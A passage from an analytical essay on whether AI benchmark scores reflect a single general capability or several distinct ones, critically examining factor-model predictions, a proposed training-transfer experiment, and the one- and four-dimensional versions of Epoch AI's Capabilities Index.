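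Elastic net, another linear method, gave a gain of 0.036, but the two decision-tree methods gave losses of 0.23 (random forests) and 0.18 (gradient boosting). Switching from the average to the three factors roughly doubled the error with random forests.

This reversal probably has more to do with the methods than with the benchmarks. The first factor predicted poorly by itself, so most of the useful information must lie in combinations of the factors. A linear regression finds a weighted sum easily. A decision tree splits on one factor at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate the same sum, and 96 models are too few to support that many splits. The tree methods also predicted less accurately than ridge regression from the average alone.

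The gain is therefore decent evidence that a plain average loses information, although a single index with better weights might recover some of it. The gain does not identify separate causes. In Thomson's model, two benchmarks that happen to draw on similar skills would predict each other better than an overall average predicts either one. Two benchmarks with the same answer format would do so too.

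When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu also kept the other three among the predictors. If all four measure an ability that the academic benchmarks don't, those three would help predict the one left out. Zhu did not remove all four at once, which would have tested how well the academic scores alone predict the economic ones.

Kearns made a similar comparison on the 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. He left out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted the relation between those capabilities and the omitted subtask on the lowest 80% of its scores, and used that fit to predict the highest 20%. This is a demanding test because it requires extrapolating from weaker performances to stronger ones.

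| Method | Average squared error on the highest scores |
|---|---|
| Kearns's model, with factors, model size and measurement error | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Kearns's model predicted better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks. The difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one subtask, which involved working out when events could have happened. His test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. Pairing them by subtask is more appropriate and gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

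Kearns's model also used size and transformed scores, whereas the principal components came from raw scores. Even a clear win for Kearns's model would therefore not have shown that factors describe capabilities better than components do.

The poor result for size alone is more convincing. Both other methods beat it on all 19 subtasks, so a model's scores contain information about its performance on an unseen task that its parameter count does not. This is hard to reconcile with Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

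### Training one skill and testing the others

Predictions from existing models can't establish what causes the scores, because nobody has intervened on the models. Kearns suggests intervening on the parts of a network linked to particular capabilities. A simpler intervention is to train a model on one skill and see whether its scores also improve on benchmarks the training didn't target.

Explanations that predict the same correlations can predict very different results for this experiment. In the table, each pair of the twelve benchmarks has a correlation of 0.79. The right-hand column gives the expected gain on each of the other eleven when training raises the score on one benchmark by one standard deviation.

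| Explanation | Gain on each other benchmark |
|---|---|
| One ability, which the training improves | 1 |
| Thomson's model, with 79% of skills used | 0.79 on average |
| Mutualism among twelve equal processes | 0.33 |
| Separate abilities that developers usually improve together | 0 |

The second figure is 0.79 because each skill the training improves has a 79% chance of also being used by another benchmark. The third comes from raising one process's limit in the mutualism equation and letting all twelve processes settle again. This effect would appear only if the other skills kept developing after the change, so a short burst of training on a finished model might not produce it.

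An experimenter could make several copies of one partly trained model, train a randomly chosen half of them on mathematics, and train the rest on the same amount of ordinary text. The two groups would then not differ in developer, size or release date. The benchmarks not targeted by the training would need different answer formats from the training material, because otherwise a gain might reflect only practice with the format.

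The benchmarks also need enough questions. At an accuracy of 50%, the difference between two models on a 500-question benchmark has a standard error of about 3 percentage points if their errors are independent. If mathematics scores rose by 10 points and a third of the gain carried over to another benchmark, the effect there would be about as large as that error. Giving both groups the same questions and averaging over several copies and benchmarks would make the effect easier to detect.

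If the gain did not transfer, the result would be ambiguous, because the training might have taught only the question types of one benchmark. That would raise the part of the score specific to that benchmark and leave other benchmarks' scores unchanged under any of the four explanations. The experimenter should first check that the gain extends to other mathematics benchmarks.

It would also be hard to distinguish a single ability from Thomson's model with one round of training, since the expected gains are 1 and 0.79. Training separate copies on many different narrow skills would help. If all training works through one ability, benchmarks should gain in proportion to their loadings, whichever skill is trained. If the skills are separate, the pattern of gains should change with the skill trained.

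The effects of damage can provide similar evidence. Van der Maas and colleagues report the objection that Thomson's model predicts general impairments from brain injuries, which sometimes cause very specific ones. Researchers could disable parts of a language model and record which benchmark scores fall. If disabling one part lowered only arithmetic scores, that would be evidence of some specialisation, but the model could still have a general ability as well.

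### One dimension by construction

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not test whether capability has one dimension, because its model assumes so. The curve in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has the same form as the two-parameter logistic model that Ali fitted to single questions. Model m's expected score on benchmark b is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)]}.$$

Each benchmark has a curve that relates a model's expected score to its index, $C_m$. The curve passes through 50% at the benchmark's difficulty, $D_b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply it rises there. Because each model has only one index value, a model with a higher index must have a higher expected score on every benchmark. If it does worse on some, those results count as noise.

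This makes it possible to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The index covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and most models have scores on only a fraction of those benchmarks. The approach mainly disadvantages specialised models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may receive a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

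Epoch AI now fits the index with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best estimate. The noise in scores can differ between benchmarks and shrinks near 0% and 100%. The published 90% intervals don't include uncertainty about whether the one-dimensional model is right.

The intervals may also be too narrow for a model with an uneven profile. The new version treats the noise on different benchmarks as independent, but a model that is unusually good at coding will beat its predicted score on several coding benchmarks together. With ten such benchmarks whose deviations correlated at 0.3, the standard error of the model's average deviation would be 1.9 times what it would be if the deviations were independent.

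*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes two more basic criticisms, which would apply even if one dimension fitted the scores perfectly. It compares the index to IQ and argues that the modelling assumptions determine the size of a unit, so equal gains in points need not be equal gains in capability. It also distinguishes a tendency to get high scores from capability itself.

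### Separate scores for mathematics and software

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for single subjects, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. Each version keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in its subject. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160.

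These scores show clear differences between models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored higher on the software index than on the general one, and lower on the mathematics index. A strict one-dimensional model can't explain a profile that persists across releases. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within one point of their general index. But we can't tell whether this favours the deep or the contingent world without knowing whether Anthropic had begun to put more work into mathematics.

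The subject scores can't show whether mathematics and software have advanced at different rates, because Epoch AI scales every version so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If the true improvement between those two models had been twice as large in mathematics as in software, both indices would still rise by 20 points. Similar long-run trends in the subject indices therefore result from the scaling and are not evidence for a shared ability.

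### A version with four skills

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. It also includes human groups as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. A single index can't account for the results of both people and models, because most people find the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI easy and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

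Each benchmark depends on a weighted sum of the four abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The post names the abilities based on the benchmarks that load most purely on each: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The four-ability model predicted left-out scores much better than the one-dimensional version, by about 1,000 on the measure used, with an uncertainty of 33.

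Part of this advantage must come from including people and the benchmarks they find easy, because a single index was bound to fit them badly. A comparison using only AI models would better test whether those models have several separate abilities.

The data are also too sparse to determine the four abilities without further assumptions. Only 6% of the table is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores for estimating four numbers. Repeated runs of the post's analysis produced different sets of abilities. They agreed only under the added assumptions that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every ability and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

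The assumption about releases makes the result harder to use as evidence on the deep and contingent worlds. When a recent model has few scores, its estimated abilities start out higher than its predecessor's. This builds some shared progress into the estimates before any data on the new model arrive.

The legacy ability may not be a separate skill. The eight benchmarks that define it most purely are old, and nobody has run them on models released after mid-2024. The analysis may have separated them partly because their scores come from a different group of models. The post proposes running them on current models, which would help show whether this fourth ability reflects a real difference in skill or only missing scores.
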